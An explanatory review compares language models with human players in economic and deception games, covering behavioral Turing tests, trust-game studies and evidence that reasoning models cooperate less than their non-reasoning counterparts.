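# Language models and people compared in deception and economic games

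## The games, and what a fair comparison needs

Economic games are small tasks with fixed rules in which people's choices affect one another's pay. Experimental economists use them to measure generosity, trust, cooperation and honesty under controlled conditions. Language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of it, can read the rules of such a game and answer with a choice. In the early 2020s researchers began giving them these tasks, along with party games and board games in which players talk, bargain and mislead one another. The researchers usually want to know whether a model splits money, keeps its word or lies as often as a person in the same position would. The answer depends a good deal on the game, on which people the model is compared with and on what the researchers count.

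### Games about money

In the dictator game, one player receives $10 and decides how much of it to give to a second player, who has no say. A purely selfish player would give nothing, but most people give something. Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-study, a statistical summary of many dictator experiments, put the average gift at about 28% of the stake, with 36% of dictators giving nothing. Small changes to the rules can change how much people give. FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in an atlas of attempts to reproduce published findings, records a re-analysis by Zhang and Ortmann (2014) that upheld Engel's results with one important exception. It found that people give less when the rules also let them take money from the other player.

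The ultimatum game adds a veto. A proposer offers a split of the $10, and the responder either accepts it or refuses, leaving both with nothing. A responder who cares only about money would accept even one dollar, so a selfish proposer who foresees this would offer the least the rules allow. Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen (2004), in *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments*, pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers actually offered 40% on average and that responders turned down 16% of offers. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi (2019) point out in *Trust Games and Beyond* that a proposer who fears rejection has a selfish reason to offer more, so the 40% shouldn't be treated as pure generosity. They add that the dictator game exists partly to remove that reason.

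The trust game has two moves. Suppose both players start with $10 and the sender passes $5 to the receiver. The experimenter triples it, so the receiver gets $15 on top of the original $10 and may send any part back. If $6 comes back, the sender finishes with $11 and the receiver with $19, and both have gained. If nothing comes back, they finish with $5 and $25. A selfish receiver keeps everything, so a selfish sender who expects this sends nothing.

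*Cultures of Kindness*, a working paper by Johnson and Mislin, averaged the results of 84 replications from 29 countries. Senders passed 51% of their money, and receivers returned 37% of the multiplied amount. At that average rate, the receiver in the round above would return $5.55 of the $15, so the sender would roughly break even, ending with $10.55.

People also send money in trust games for reasons other than trust. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi describe an experiment by the economist James Cox, which later researchers have used as a benchmark for language models. Cox ran the ordinary trust game with one group and, with another, a version in which the experimenter still tripled the money but the receiver could return nothing. Senders passed $5.97 on average in the ordinary game and $3.63, about 60% as much, when they could get nothing back. In *The determinants of trust*, Kovacs, Dunaiski and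 colleagues (2024) studied representative samples from six countries, 7,236 people in all. The best single predictor of how much a person sent was how much they gave away in a dictator game, though it accounted for only 13% of the variation.

Kovacs and colleagues had the same people play a public goods game in groups of four. Each player starts with 10 units of money and decides how much to put into a joint project. The experimenter multiplies the total by 1.6 and divides the result equally among the four, regardless of who contributed. Each unit contributed returns 1.6 to the group but 0.4 to the person who put it in, so a selfish player contributes nothing. If all four put in everything, each ends with 16. If three do and the fourth contributes nothing, the fourth ends with 22 and the others with 12.

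In games of this kind, people typically start by contributing between 40% and 60% of what they hold. Contributions fall over repeated rounds, and by the last round about 70% of players contribute nothing. A human "cooperation rate" in this game therefore depends heavily on which round it comes from, and it also depends on the setting. Zelmer (2001), in *Linear Public Goods Experiments*, pooled 28 studies and found that groups contributed more when members could communicate, when the group stayed the same and when the instructions framed contributing positively.

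The prisoner's dilemma reduces the same conflict to two players and two options. Suppose each player earns $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector earns $5 and the cooperator earns nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does ($5 against $3, or $1 against nothing), so two selfish players who meet once both defect and earn $1 each. If they play repeatedly without knowing which round is the last, defecting can earn a player less overall, because the other player may stop cooperating in later rounds.

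Many people cooperate even when they play only once. How many do so depends on the payoffs and on whether the players can talk beforehand, so there is no single human rate to compare a model with. Scoring also varies, because some versions let players choose how much to contribute. For those versions, *Supplementary Materials for Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States?* (for a meta-analysis of experiments from 1956 to 2017) defines cooperation as the percentage of the starting money that a player contributes. An average of 50% can then mean that everyone gave half, or that half the players gave everything and the rest gave nothing.

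### Games about information and talk

Players don't need to communicate in any of the five games above, so these games can't be used to detect lying. Detecting a lie requires a game in which one player knows something the other doesn't.

In the sender-receiver game a sender sees the result of a die roll and sends the receiver a message of the form "the outcome was 4". The receiver then guesses the number. A correct guess triggers one division of money, a wrong guess another, and only the sender knows what the two divisions are. Suppose a correct guess pays both players $5, while a wrong one pays the sender $8 and the receiver $2. The sender now has a reason to lie. Capraro (2018), in *Gender differences in lying in sender-receiver games*, calls this a black lie, one that benefits the liar at the other's expense. Different payoffs produce altruistic white lies, which cost the liar and help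 the receiver, and Pareto white lies, which help both. (Spiteful lies, which hurt both, are also possible, but not one of the 65 experimental treatments that Capraro collected used them.)

Selfish play is harder to predict here than in the dictator game. A selfish sender should lie to a receiver who believes every message but does better telling the truth to one who believes none. Capraro, Perc and Vilone (2019), in *The evolution of lying in well-mixed populations*, find that under black-lie payoffs the only stable combination of strategies has the sender telling the truth one time in six. A number picked at random would be right exactly that often, so the message gives the receiver no information.

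The private die-roll task has no second player. In the version by Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi that Capraro describes, a person rolls a die where nobody can see it and reports the result. The experimenter pays the number reported, except that a six pays nothing, so a selfish participant always reports five. Nobody can identify an individual liar, since some people do roll a five. But if a large group reported honestly, each number would appear about a sixth of the time, so the surplus of high-paying numbers gives an estimate of how much the group lied.

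Mafia, also known as Werewolf, is a party game and the model for most social-deduction games, in which some players have a secret hostile role and the others try to identify them by talking. The mafia know one another and are expected to lie about their role. Each night they secretly remove a player. Each day all remaining players, including the mafia, argue over who the mafia are and vote to expel someone. The other players, called the town, win by expelling all the mafia, and the mafia win once they make up half of the remaining players.

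Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, each of whom commands a European power in the years before the First World War. The board has 34 supply centres, and a player who holds 18 of them wins. Before each turn the players negotiate, then write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. In full-press Diplomacy, they negotiate through unrestricted private messages. Players need allies to get far, but the rules don't enforce agreements. Economists call such messages cheap talk because players give up nothing to send them and aren't bound by what they say.

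### What counts as deception, and what a rate of it measures

Researchers who report that a model "deceived" may mean any of four things. One is that it made a false statement, such as when the sender saw a 3 and wrote "the outcome was 5". Scoring this takes no judgment if the experimenter has recorded the true number.

A broken promise is harder to interpret. If a Diplomacy player tells an ally that an army will support the attack on Munich and then orders the army elsewhere, the player may have been lying from the start, or may have meant it and changed plans after another message came in. The follow-through rate, the share of agreements that a player carries out, is the same in both cases. It measures reliability, and it can be low for a player who never lied.

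When a player withholds a fact, the transcript may contain no false sentences. For example, someone selling a used car might know that the gearbox is failing but talk about the new tyres instead. Whether this is deception depends on what the seller was obliged to tell the buyer, which the rules of a bargaining experiment often don't specify.

A fair comparison also has to account for the role that the rules assign. A mafia player who claims to be an innocent townsperson deliberately says something false to people who will be worse off for believing it, but everyone at the table agreed to this, and few people would call a friend dishonest for it. A comparison should therefore not treat a count of false statements from Mafia as equivalent to a count from the sender-receiver game, even though the statements may look much the same.

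A sender who expects not to be believed can mislead the receiver by telling the truth. Capraro and colleagues, following the economist Matthias Sutter, call this "sophisticated deception". Counting only false statements would classify this sender as honest. Capraro mentions a variant of the game that avoids this problem by giving the receiver no choice, so the sender's decision alone determines the payment.

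The assigned role also brings out a difference between inclination and ability. Inclination is how often a player deceives or cooperates when free to choose. The die-roll task measures it, because nobody asks the participant to lie and lying takes no skill. Ability is how well a player deceives when the task calls for it. The share of games that a player wins as mafia is only a rough measure of ability, because it also depends on how gullible the town is. A player may be good at deceiving but not inclined to do it, like an actor who lies convincingly on stage but honestly reports a roll of one. A model that wins most of its games as mafia has shown that it can mislead people, which matters for anyone worried about misuse, but we can't estimate from its win rate how often it would misreport a die roll. We also can't infer ability from a low rate of lying, which may come from honesty or from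 a failure to notice that lying pays.

### Archived data and live play

There are two main ways to compare a model with people. The cheaper one uses archived data from people who played the game in an earlier study. The researcher gives the model the rules, collects its choices and compares them with the archived ones. The behavioral Turing test is a formal version of this, in which the researcher tests whether the model's choices can be told apart from the human ones. The other way is live play, where people and models play each other in the same session.

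Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, compared GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and several weaker models with Cox's existing human results. In the trust game, GPT-4 sent an average of $6.90 of its $10, and Cox's participants sent about $6.00. When the receiver could return nothing, GPT-4 sent $6.30 and people sent $3.60, drops of 60 cents and $2.40. Xie and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 anticipates reciprocity as humans do, because it also sends more when money can come back. But its drop was much smaller, so most of what looked like trust in its play was probably closer to plain giving, or a habit of naming numbers around six.

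The two sides also received different tasks. Xie and colleagues gave the model 53 invented characters to play, each with a name, age, job and background that GPT-4 itself had written, and had it state its beliefs, desires and intentions before naming an amount. Cox's participants played as themselves. Any of these differences could change the answer, and Zelmer's result on positive framing shows that instructions affect people too. A comparison is hard to interpret unless both sides get the same instructions or the researcher has checked that the differences don't affect the results.

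Stakes are harder to equalize. Cox's participants went home with the money they kept, whereas a model reads that it has $10 and can spend none of it. Human choices depend on how real the money is and how much of it there is. In the ultimatum experiments that Oosterbeek and colleagues pooled, proposers offered a smaller share as the sum to be divided grew. In *Trust games*, the published version of their meta-analysis of 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants, Johnson and Mislin (2011) found that people send less when the experimenter will pay out only some choices, picked at random. Experiments would have to test whether a stated sum affects a model in a similar way, because copying the dollar amounts into the prompt cannot settle that.

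The result also depends on which human study is used for comparison. Across the replications in *Cultures of Kindness*, the average amount sent ranged from 9% to 88% of the endowment, and differences in experimental procedure explained about 40% of the variation. In *Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms*, senders passed 29% in one experiment and 38% in another, compared with nearly 52% in the original trust study. GPT-4 looks far more trusting than the mobile players but only slightly more trusting than Cox's participants. The 90-cent gap between GPT-4 and Cox's participants is smaller than the typical spread between human studies, which was about $1.40 on a $10 endowment.

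Live play avoids much of this trouble because people and models face the same rules in the same session, and the human data need not come from twenty-year-old laboratory experiments. But each side now reacts to the other. If people cooperate less in a mixed session, the model may have provoked them, or they may have guessed what they were playing against. Researchers call the second effect, in which people cooperate less with a partner they know to be a machine, the machine penalty. Older studies hinted at it. *Trust games* reports that people send less to a simulated counterpart than to a real one. The economists Bohnet and Zeckhauser, whose experiment Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi summarize, found that people wanted better odds before trusting a person than before taking a lottery with identical payoffs, apparently because betrayal hurts in a way that bad luck does not. Because beliefs about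 the partner can affect play, both sides need the same information about whom they are playing, as well as about the payoffs and the number of rounds.

Even then, scores for models and people can look similar but measure different things. Kovacs and colleagues report that their receivers returned 34% of the available money and say this resembles the 37% in Johnson and Mislin's earlier meta-analysis. But Kovacs and colleagues count the receiver's own starting $10 as available, while Johnson and Mislin count only the multiplied transfer. If a sender passes $5 and it is tripled to $15, a return of 34% of $25 is $8.50, a profit of $3.50 for the sender. A return of 37% of $15 is $5.55, a profit of only $0.55.

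Measures of lying are more prone to this kind of error, because few games provide as clear a record of the truth as a die roll does. In negotiation or Diplomacy, someone has to read the messages and decide which were lies, and this is often a judge model, a language model that labels transcripts. Suppose a judge model labels the machine's messages, while the human figure comes from what players admit after the game. People may forget their lies or not admit them, and the judge may mistake a change of plan for a lie, so the model could appear to lie more than people even if it didn't.

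## The behavioral Turing test: are a model's choices distinguishable from a person's?

The behavioral Turing test uses only choices, so researchers don't have to label messages. If a model gives away $50 of $100, the researcher counts how many people gave the same amount. The test is named after Alan Turing's imitation game, in which an interrogator tries to tell which of two players is a machine. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran the conversational version, in which people question both players. The behavioral version has no conversation, and a statistical rule replaces the interrogator.

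Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *A Turing Test*, published in PNAS in 2024. They tested two of OpenAI's models from March 2023, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, which they called ChatGPT-3 and ChatGPT-4. Both are long out of date, and in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) found that ten newer models varied substantially in how they played. The 2023 results are still worth examining closely because later researchers have reused the scoring rule and the human data.

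### The people, the games and the rule

The study compares the chatbots with 108,314 people from more than 50 countries. Of these, 19,719 only filled in a personality questionnaire. The other 88,595, mostly college and high-school students, played the games between 2015 and 2023 on MobLab, a platform for classroom economics experiments.

The questionnaire turned out to be a poor guide to play. ChatGPT-4 described itself as less agreeable than about two thirds of the human respondents did, yet in most of the games it was more generous than the typical person. (Mei and colleagues point out that agreeableness and a tendency to cooperate are different things.)

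Five of the six games are the money games described earlier, with new stakes. The proposer in the ultimatum game, the sender in the trust game and the dictator each have $100. The responder in the ultimatum game names the smallest offer they would accept. In the public goods game, each of four players has $20, and everyone receives half of the total contributed. The prisoner's dilemma lasts five rounds and pays $400 each for mutual cooperation, $300 each for mutual defection, and $700 to a lone defector, whose partner gets nothing.

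The sixth, the bomb risk game, measures attitudes to risk and has one player. One of 100 boxes hides a bomb. The player decides how many boxes to open and earns a point for each, but loses everything if the bomb is among them. Opening 50 gives the highest average return, 25 points, while opening 80 averages 16 because the player has a one-in-five chance of keeping the 80 points.

Mei and colleagues had each chatbot play each role at least 30 times in separate sessions. The chatbots received the same instructions as the people but no money, so their choices were hypothetical.

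To score a role, the test compared one of the chatbot's choices with one person's choice, both picked at random. The choice that was more common among all the people who had played that role counted as the more human one. If both were equally common, usually because they were the same choice, the comparison was a tie. The test made 10,000 such comparisons and, as a benchmark, also compared randomly chosen people with each other.

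The rule is easy to see in the prisoner's dilemma, which has only two choices. In the first round, ChatGPT-4 cooperated in 91.7% of sessions and people cooperated in 45.1%. Since most people defected, defecting counted as more human. ChatGPT-4 could win only when it defected and the person cooperated, which happened in 8.3% × 45.1% = 3.8% of comparisons. It lost when it cooperated and the person defected, which happened in 91.7% × 54.9% = 50.3%. The remaining 45.9% were ties.

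The table gives ChatGPT-4's results in all eight roles. The last column shows how often one person beat another.

| Game and role | ChatGPT-4 wins | Tie | ChatGPT-4 loses | Person beats person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 45.6% | 20.6% | 33.9% | 39.7% |
| Ultimatum, proposer | 66.1% | 33.9% | 0% | 39.6% |
| Ultimatum, responder | 38.8% | 18.6% | 42.6% | 41.3% |
| Trust, sender | 24.8% | 10.0% | 65.2% | 42.4% |
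| Trust, receiver | 53.0% | 18.6% | 28.4% | 41.3% |
| Public goods | 63.4% | 20.6% | 15.9% | 42.9% |
| Bomb risk | 66.0% | 18.5% | 15.5% | 43.7% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3.8% | 45.9% | 50.3% | 24.8% |
| Average | 45.2% | 23.5% | 31.3% | 39.5% |

ChatGPT-4 won more often than a random person in five of the eight roles and on average, so Mei and colleagues conclude that it passes. ChatGPT-3 did better than a person only as the receiver in the trust game and in the bomb risk game, and it failed overall.

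### Why a player can pass without playing like people

Suppose 60% of people choose option A, 30% choose B and 10% choose C. A player who always picks A ties with the 60% who also pick A and beats the other 40%. A player who picks each option as often as people do wins 27% of comparisons, ties 46% and loses 27%, exactly as a real person would. So the rule scores a player who never varies above one who perfectly imitates the population.

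For example, ChatGPT-4 offered $50, an even split, in every session as proposer in the ultimatum game. This was also the most common human offer, so the model never lost. But its tie rate implies that only about a third of people offered $50. The other two thirds made different offers, and each of those counted as a win for the model.

Mei and colleagues discuss this in a footnote. Their interrogator knows how people play but not how the chatbot plays, which they think is closer to Turing's idea. They accept that an interrogator who knew both would catch a machine that always made the most common human choice. In the example with A, B and C, such an interrogator would know that the machine never picks B or C, and so could identify the person whenever one of those came up. This would happen in 40% of comparisons, the same ones the machine wins under the published rule.

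A model can pass the test even if its average is far from the human one. In the dictator game, ChatGPT-4 gave $50 every time and people gave $25.68 on average, yet ChatGPT-4 beat the human benchmark. In the trust game, it lost 65% of the comparisons even though its average was close to the human one. The payoffs that Mei and colleagues report imply that people sent about $44 of their $100 and ChatGPT-4 about $46, but ChatGPT-4 usually sent half, whereas people tended towards the extremes. The two averages are therefore a better guide than the test to whether a model is more trusting than people.

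Failing the test can be as misleading as passing it. ChatGPT-4 did badly in the prisoner's dilemma because it cooperated, but 45% of people also cooperated. A model that always defected would never have lost a comparison, even though it would have matched only the 55% of people who defected.

ChatGPT-4's choices varied much less than people's, and as dictator and proposer they didn't vary at all. Mei and colleagues rightly caution against concluding too much from this alone. The human choices came from thousands of people who mostly played once, while the chatbot's came from asking one system the same question repeatedly. A single person asked 30 times might also give much the same answer each time. The low variation matters more if a researcher wants the model to stand in for a population, or if one model makes decisions for a very large number of users.

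*How Different AI Chatbots Behave?* (2024), a follow-up by the same group, covers later models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It acknowledges that the test can't capture the whole distribution of choices and adds a measure of the distance between a model's distribution and the human one. A version of GPT-3.5 is closest to people on that measure, even though GPT-3.5 failed the original test.

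### What the chatbots appeared to maximize

Mei and colleagues also asked what goal would best account for the choices. They assumed that a player maximizes a weighted average of the two players' payoffs:

b × own payoff + (1 − b) × partner's payoff

A purely selfish player has b = 1, a purely selfless one has b = 0, and one who cares equally about their own payoff and their partner's has b = 0.5. For each value of b, the researchers calculated the best result available against typical human partners and measured the fraction by which each choice fell short of it. For example, if b = 1, the best result for a dictator is getting the full $100. A dictator who gives away $50 gets half of that, which is a shortfall of 0.5 and a squared error of 0.25. They averaged the squared errors and looked for the b with the smallest average.

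The best fit was b = 0.5 for both chatbots and b = 0.6 for people. The claim that the chatbots act as if they were maximizing the average of both players' payoffs is based on this result. The difference from people is small, since the average error in fitting people's choices was 0.04 at b = 0.6 and 0.05 at b = 0.5.

The dictator game has a bigger problem because the two payoffs always add up to $100. When b = 0.5, the payoffs have equal weight, so an even split scores 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 50 = 50, and keeping everything scores 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50. Every other split also scores 50, so b = 0.5 fits a player who keeps everything as well as one who gives everything away.

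The same is true of the receiver in the trust game, who also divides a fixed sum, and of the public goods game as Mei and colleagues set it up. In that game, each dollar contributed costs the giver a net 50 cents and gives every other player 50 cents, so the two amounts cancel out when the giver and one partner are weighted equally. The equal-weights formula therefore could not have fitted badly in three of the seven roles with a partner, whatever the chatbots did.

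Mei and colleagues recognize that the simple formula ignores how a total is divided. Their remedy is a second formula that takes the square root of each payoff before weighting it, then squares the result:

(b × √own payoff + (1 − b) × √partner's payoff)²

With b = 0.5, an even split of $100 scores 50, a split of $75 and $25 scores about 47, and keeping everything scores 25. Equal weights now favor equal shares, and the differences between the players are clearer. In a further statistical estimate based on this formula, the weight on one's own payoff in the dictator game was 0.66 for people, 0.58 for ChatGPT-3 and 0.50 for ChatGPT-4. For receivers in the trust game, it was 0.48, 0.30 and 0.40 respectively, but for senders it was 0.57 for all three. The estimates from the second formula therefore support the claim that the chatbots were more generous than people when dividing a fixed sum,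 though they give little reason to think the chatbots had a different motive when deciding whether to trust someone.

The equal-weights account doesn't fit the ultimatum game, where the best fit for both people and chatbots was fully selfish (b = 1). An even split was close to the most profitable offer, because the human responders would have turned down many of the lower ones. Against those responders, ChatGPT-4's even offers would have earned it $45.98 on average, while human proposers earned $33.51.

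Cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma would have cost ChatGPT-4 money. Against human partners, its first-round choices would have earned it about $205, compared with $345 for a typical person, while its partner would have earned $531. When it cooperated in the first round and the other player defected, ChatGPT-4 always switched to defection in the second. By the third round it was cooperating again in 25 of 30 sessions, even though the other player had continued to defect.

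### Changing the instructions or the earlier role

Small changes to the prompt had large effects on some of these results. ChatGPT-3 gave away $35 on average as dictator. It gave $46 when Mei and colleagues asked it to explain its choice, and $42 when the prompt mentioned a game host handing over the money. ChatGPT-4 kept giving $50 in both cases.

ChatGPT-4 was less consistent as a responder in the ultimatum game. When the prompt assigned it no occupation, the minimum offers it would accept clustered at $1 and $50. It usually accepted $1 when told to act as a mathematician and usually demanded $50 when told to act as a legislator. A reader who saw only the mathematician result might have concluded that ChatGPT-4 cared only about money, while one who saw only the legislator result might have concluded that it strongly valued fairness.

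The paid web version of ChatGPT generally resembled ChatGPT-4, but in the trust game it sent an average of $19.60, less than half of what ChatGPT-4 sent.

Mei and colleagues also had the chatbots play two roles in succession. After playing the receiver in the trust game, both chatbots sent more as senders, and after playing the sender, both returned more as receivers. After ChatGPT-4 had played the proposer in the ultimatum game, the median minimum offer it would accept as a responder fell to $15. Mei and colleagues write that the chatbots behaved "as if" they were learning from experience. People also change how they play after seeing a game from the other side, but the chatbots played both roles in one chat session. Their earlier answers were still in the conversation and would not carry over to a new one.

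They call this part of the work far from systematic. In particular, they didn't compare the size of these shifts with the effect of the same changes on people.

### Four models from 2024 and 2025

In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) applied the test to four newer models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, and small versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. None is a reasoning model, which is trained to write out a long chain of thought before answering. Each model played the dictator, ultimatum, public goods and bomb risk games 100 times per role, and the researchers compared the results with the human data from the original study. They left out the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma, the two games in which ChatGPT-4 had done worst.

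GPT-4o passed in all five roles. DeepSeek failed as dictator, where it gave more than people did and lost 78% of its comparisons. Qwen failed as proposer in the ultimatum game, where it offered more than people did and lost 67%. Llama failed as dictator, losing 71%, and in one other game.

The standard for passing was fairly low. Wang and colleagues count a model as passing if it wins or ties more than half of its comparisons, and two people compared with each other do so about 60% of the time. As a responder, GPT-4o said in all 100 runs that it would accept $1, which fewer than a fifth of people would do. It won 35% of its comparisons and tied 17%, which was just enough to pass but worse than a random person would have done. A business that let GPT-4o bargain for it because of this result would have an agent that would accept almost any offer.

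They also applied the test to a measure of consistency, which is how well a player's choices over 25 budgets fit together as those of someone with stable preferences. GPT-4o and DeepSeek had nearly perfect scores, significantly better than those of people in an earlier study, and all four models passed the test. Presumably perfect or nearly perfect scores were also common among people, so the models could differ measurably from people as a group and still pass.

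Wang and colleagues conclude that more advanced models can behave like humans while less capable ones fall short. Their own figures on variety point to another explanation. They express the spread of choices as a standard deviation divided by the range of possible answers, averaged over the five roles. It was 0.231 for people, 0.218 for Llama, 0.110 for Qwen, 0.054 for GPT-4o and 0.030 for DeepSeek. Llama, which failed most often, was the only model that varied nearly as much as people do. Under this scoring rule a varied player will often land on uncommon choices and lose, whereas one that sticks to a common choice will do well. (Sticking to an uncommon choice is worse still, as DeepSeek's result in the dictator game suggests.)

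Comparing whole populations can produce a different ranking. In *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments in game theory*, Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) made this comparison with three open models. Llama reproduced human patterns of cooperation, while Qwen stayed close to the Nash equilibrium, in which each player's choice is the most profitable response to the others'. Wang and colleagues used different games, so the two studies don't contradict each other, but Llama's failures in the Turing test are only weak evidence that it is a poor model of human players.

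The format of the question also affected the models' choices. Wang and colleagues reran the games with 14 assigned identities, such as an age group or an occupation, which significantly changed the average choice in 36% of cases. Occupations had more effect than other identities. When the models had to pick from a menu of 21 amounts instead of naming their own, the average changed significantly in 11 of the 20 combinations of model and role. A model that passes with one format may therefore fail with another, even if the game's rules and payoffs are identical.

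## Later models against archived human play: does the generosity last?

In 2023 ChatGPT-4 gave away half its money in the dictator game and cooperated in the first round of the prisoner's dilemma about twice as often as people did. But Xie and colleagues found that most of the characters played by GPT-3.5 sent less in the trust game than the average person. Researchers have since tested dozens of other models, and the early finding doesn't hold as a general rule. Some newer models cooperate far more than people, some almost never cooperate, and even models from the same company can differ in this way.

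### Trust games

In a single round of the trust game, the amount returned is a fair measure of generosity. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025) compared the amounts returned by ChatGPT-4, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard (now Gemini) with those returned by people. The models were the public web versions from late 2023 and early 2024. The human data came from an earlier testosterone experiment with 82 participants, all women.

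Both players started with 12 points. The sender could send 0, 4, 8 or 12, and the experimenter tripled the amount. The chatbots and the women all sent about half. As receivers, the women returned 17% of what they held and the chatbots 23% to 32%. If the sender sends 8 points, the receiver holds 36, and the sender needs 22% of that back to break even. A return of 17% leaves the sender about two points down, and a return of 32% about 3.5 points up.

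But 17% is low for people. Johnson and Mislin's average return of 37% is a share of the tripled money only, so in this example it comes to about 9 of the receiver's 36 points, or 25%. The chatbots look about as generous as people against that benchmark.

When the same two players met for six rounds, the chatbots no longer behaved alike. In the first round people returned 34%, twice as much as in the single game, presumably because building trust could now earn them more in later rounds. ChatGPT-4 returned 51%, while Claude and Bard returned between 17% and 21%. When a receiver returned 10 percentage points more, human senders raised their next transfer by about 14 points. ChatGPT-4 and Bard hardly changed their transfers in response, and Claude sent slightly less after a generous return.

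The procedure may explain some of this. Ou and colleagues had each chatbot play both sides of five repeated games in a single request, so the chatbots may have been inventing plausible results more than responding to a partner. Telling a chatbot to play a selfish or an unselfish person also changed the amounts, by at least twice as much as switching to another chatbot did. GPT-4's median transfer was 70% in Xie and colleagues' study, where it played invented people, compared with about half here with no character. The characters may therefore account for some of GPT-4's apparent trust in that study.

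A year later, some of OpenAI's newer models stopped trusting altogether under one of three instructions. In *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT*, Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan (2025) had models play the sender in a ten-round trust game, with $10 to spend in each round. The receiver was a program that always returned none, half or all of the tripled money. The prompt told the model to be helpful, to maximize profit or to seek risk.

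A sender paired with the receiver that returned everything could earn $300 by passing all $10 every round. When told to maximize profit, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini sent nothing and earned $100, a third of the maximum. Its written reasoning described the ten-round game as "one-shot" and concluded that the receiver would keep whatever it got. Because o1-mini never sent anything, no round could contradict that conclusion. Its successor, o3-mini, earned 40% of the maximum, compared with 70% for the older GPT-4o-mini and 75% for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model.

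Li and colleagues describe this as a collapse of trust, but the collapse depended on the instruction. When told to be helpful, o3-mini earned 96% of the maximum with the same receiver, the best result of any model. When told to seek risk, it gave all its money to a receiver that never returned any. The study had no human participants, so we don't know how much people would have sent if told to maximize profit.

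### Cooperation with and without reasoning

Both models that stopped trusting were reasoning models, and a larger experiment suggests that this may not be a coincidence. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) takes its title from a 2012 study of people by David Rand and colleagues. Rand's participants contributed more in a public goods game when they decided quickly, which he interpreted as a sign that cooperation is intuitive and that reflection makes people more selfish. Other researchers dispute that interpretation. Li and Shirado tested whether models follow the same pattern.

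The first experiment tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model without built-in reasoning, in a four-player public goods game. Each player either keeps 100 points or puts them all into a pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. Each 100-point contribution therefore returns only 50 points to the player who made it. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials. Its contribution rate fell to roughly 40% when it had to write out five or six steps of reasoning first, and to 33% with 15 steps. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again also cut the rate by more than half.

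Li and Shirado then compared four pairs of closely related models, with only one model in each pair using reasoning. Every model played each of six one-shot games 100 times. The table shows the three games that measure cooperation.

| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Dictator, average share given | Prisoner's dilemma, cooperated | Public goods, contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 50% → 42% | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
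| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47% → 30% | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 49% → 28% | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → same, with extended thinking | 41% → 32% | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

Cooperation was lower with reasoning in every pair, but the size of the drop varied widely. Claude's cooperation hardly changed in the two dilemmas, and DeepSeek-V3 cooperated little even without reasoning.

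The other three games measure whether a player will punish unfairness at its own expense. In the ultimatum game, Li and Shirado recorded the smallest offer that the model would accept. In the second game, the model has given 50 points to a partner who gave nothing, and can give up 6 points to take 30 from that partner. In the third, the model is a bystander and can give up the same amount to punish a player who took points from someone else. OpenAI's o1 punished less than GPT-4o in all three games. As a bystander, it punished in 59% of trials, compared with 98% for GPT-4o. Gemini showed the same pattern. With DeepSeek and Claude, reasoning reduced punishment of the model's own partner but increased it in the other two games. In the ultimatum game, for instance, DeepSeek-R1 required at least 22% of the money, while DeepSeek-V3 required only 10%.

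Li and Shirado didn't test people, and a drop in a model's generosity doesn't necessarily put it below the human level. In the dictator game, people give about 28% on average, and reasoning brought three of the four models close to that. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) cites human averages of about 37% for cooperation in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas and 38% for contributions to public goods. But in these two games, reasoning took the OpenAI and Google models from far above the human averages to well below them.

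Li and Shirado had GPT-4o and o1 play ten rounds of the public goods game in groups of four. In groups with two of each, GPT-4o started at 95% cooperation and o1 at 20%. Their rates then moved closer together, and the group ended below 50%. Within mixed groups, o1 earned more because it kept its points and shared in what GPT-4o contributed. But groups of only GPT-4o earned an average of 3,932 points, compared with 740 for groups of only o1.

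### Self-interest, or a problem to solve?

These models' generosity may be only a habit of quick answers, with reasoning revealing their underlying self-interest. Or reasoning may lead a model to treat the prompt as a textbook exercise, where the expected answer is to defect. The difference matters outside the laboratory because a self-interested model would pursue its own gain in any negotiation, while a model solving exercises might do so only when the situation resembled one.

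The trust game results favor the textbook explanation. A player seeking profit would have sent a small amount early on to see what came back, an option that DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning included. o1-mini gave up $200 of a possible $300 by applying the solution to a one-round game in all ten rounds.

GPT-4o's reasoning steps in the public goods game are harder to interpret. In an example from Li and Shirado, the last step was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest", although the prompt hadn't told the model to earn as much as possible. GPT-4o may have inferred that goal from the fact that the exercise was about points, or it may have supplied the goal itself.

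Some of the results don't fit either explanation. Keeping everything is both the selfish and the textbook choice for a dictator, but o1 did so in only 16% of trials. DeepSeek-R1 never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, yet as a bystander it paid to punish in all 100 trials, which earned it nothing. Li and Shirado suggest that training on human feedback may teach models to give cooperative answers, and that reasoning methods may carry over a competitive approach from programs built to win at poker, but they didn't test this.

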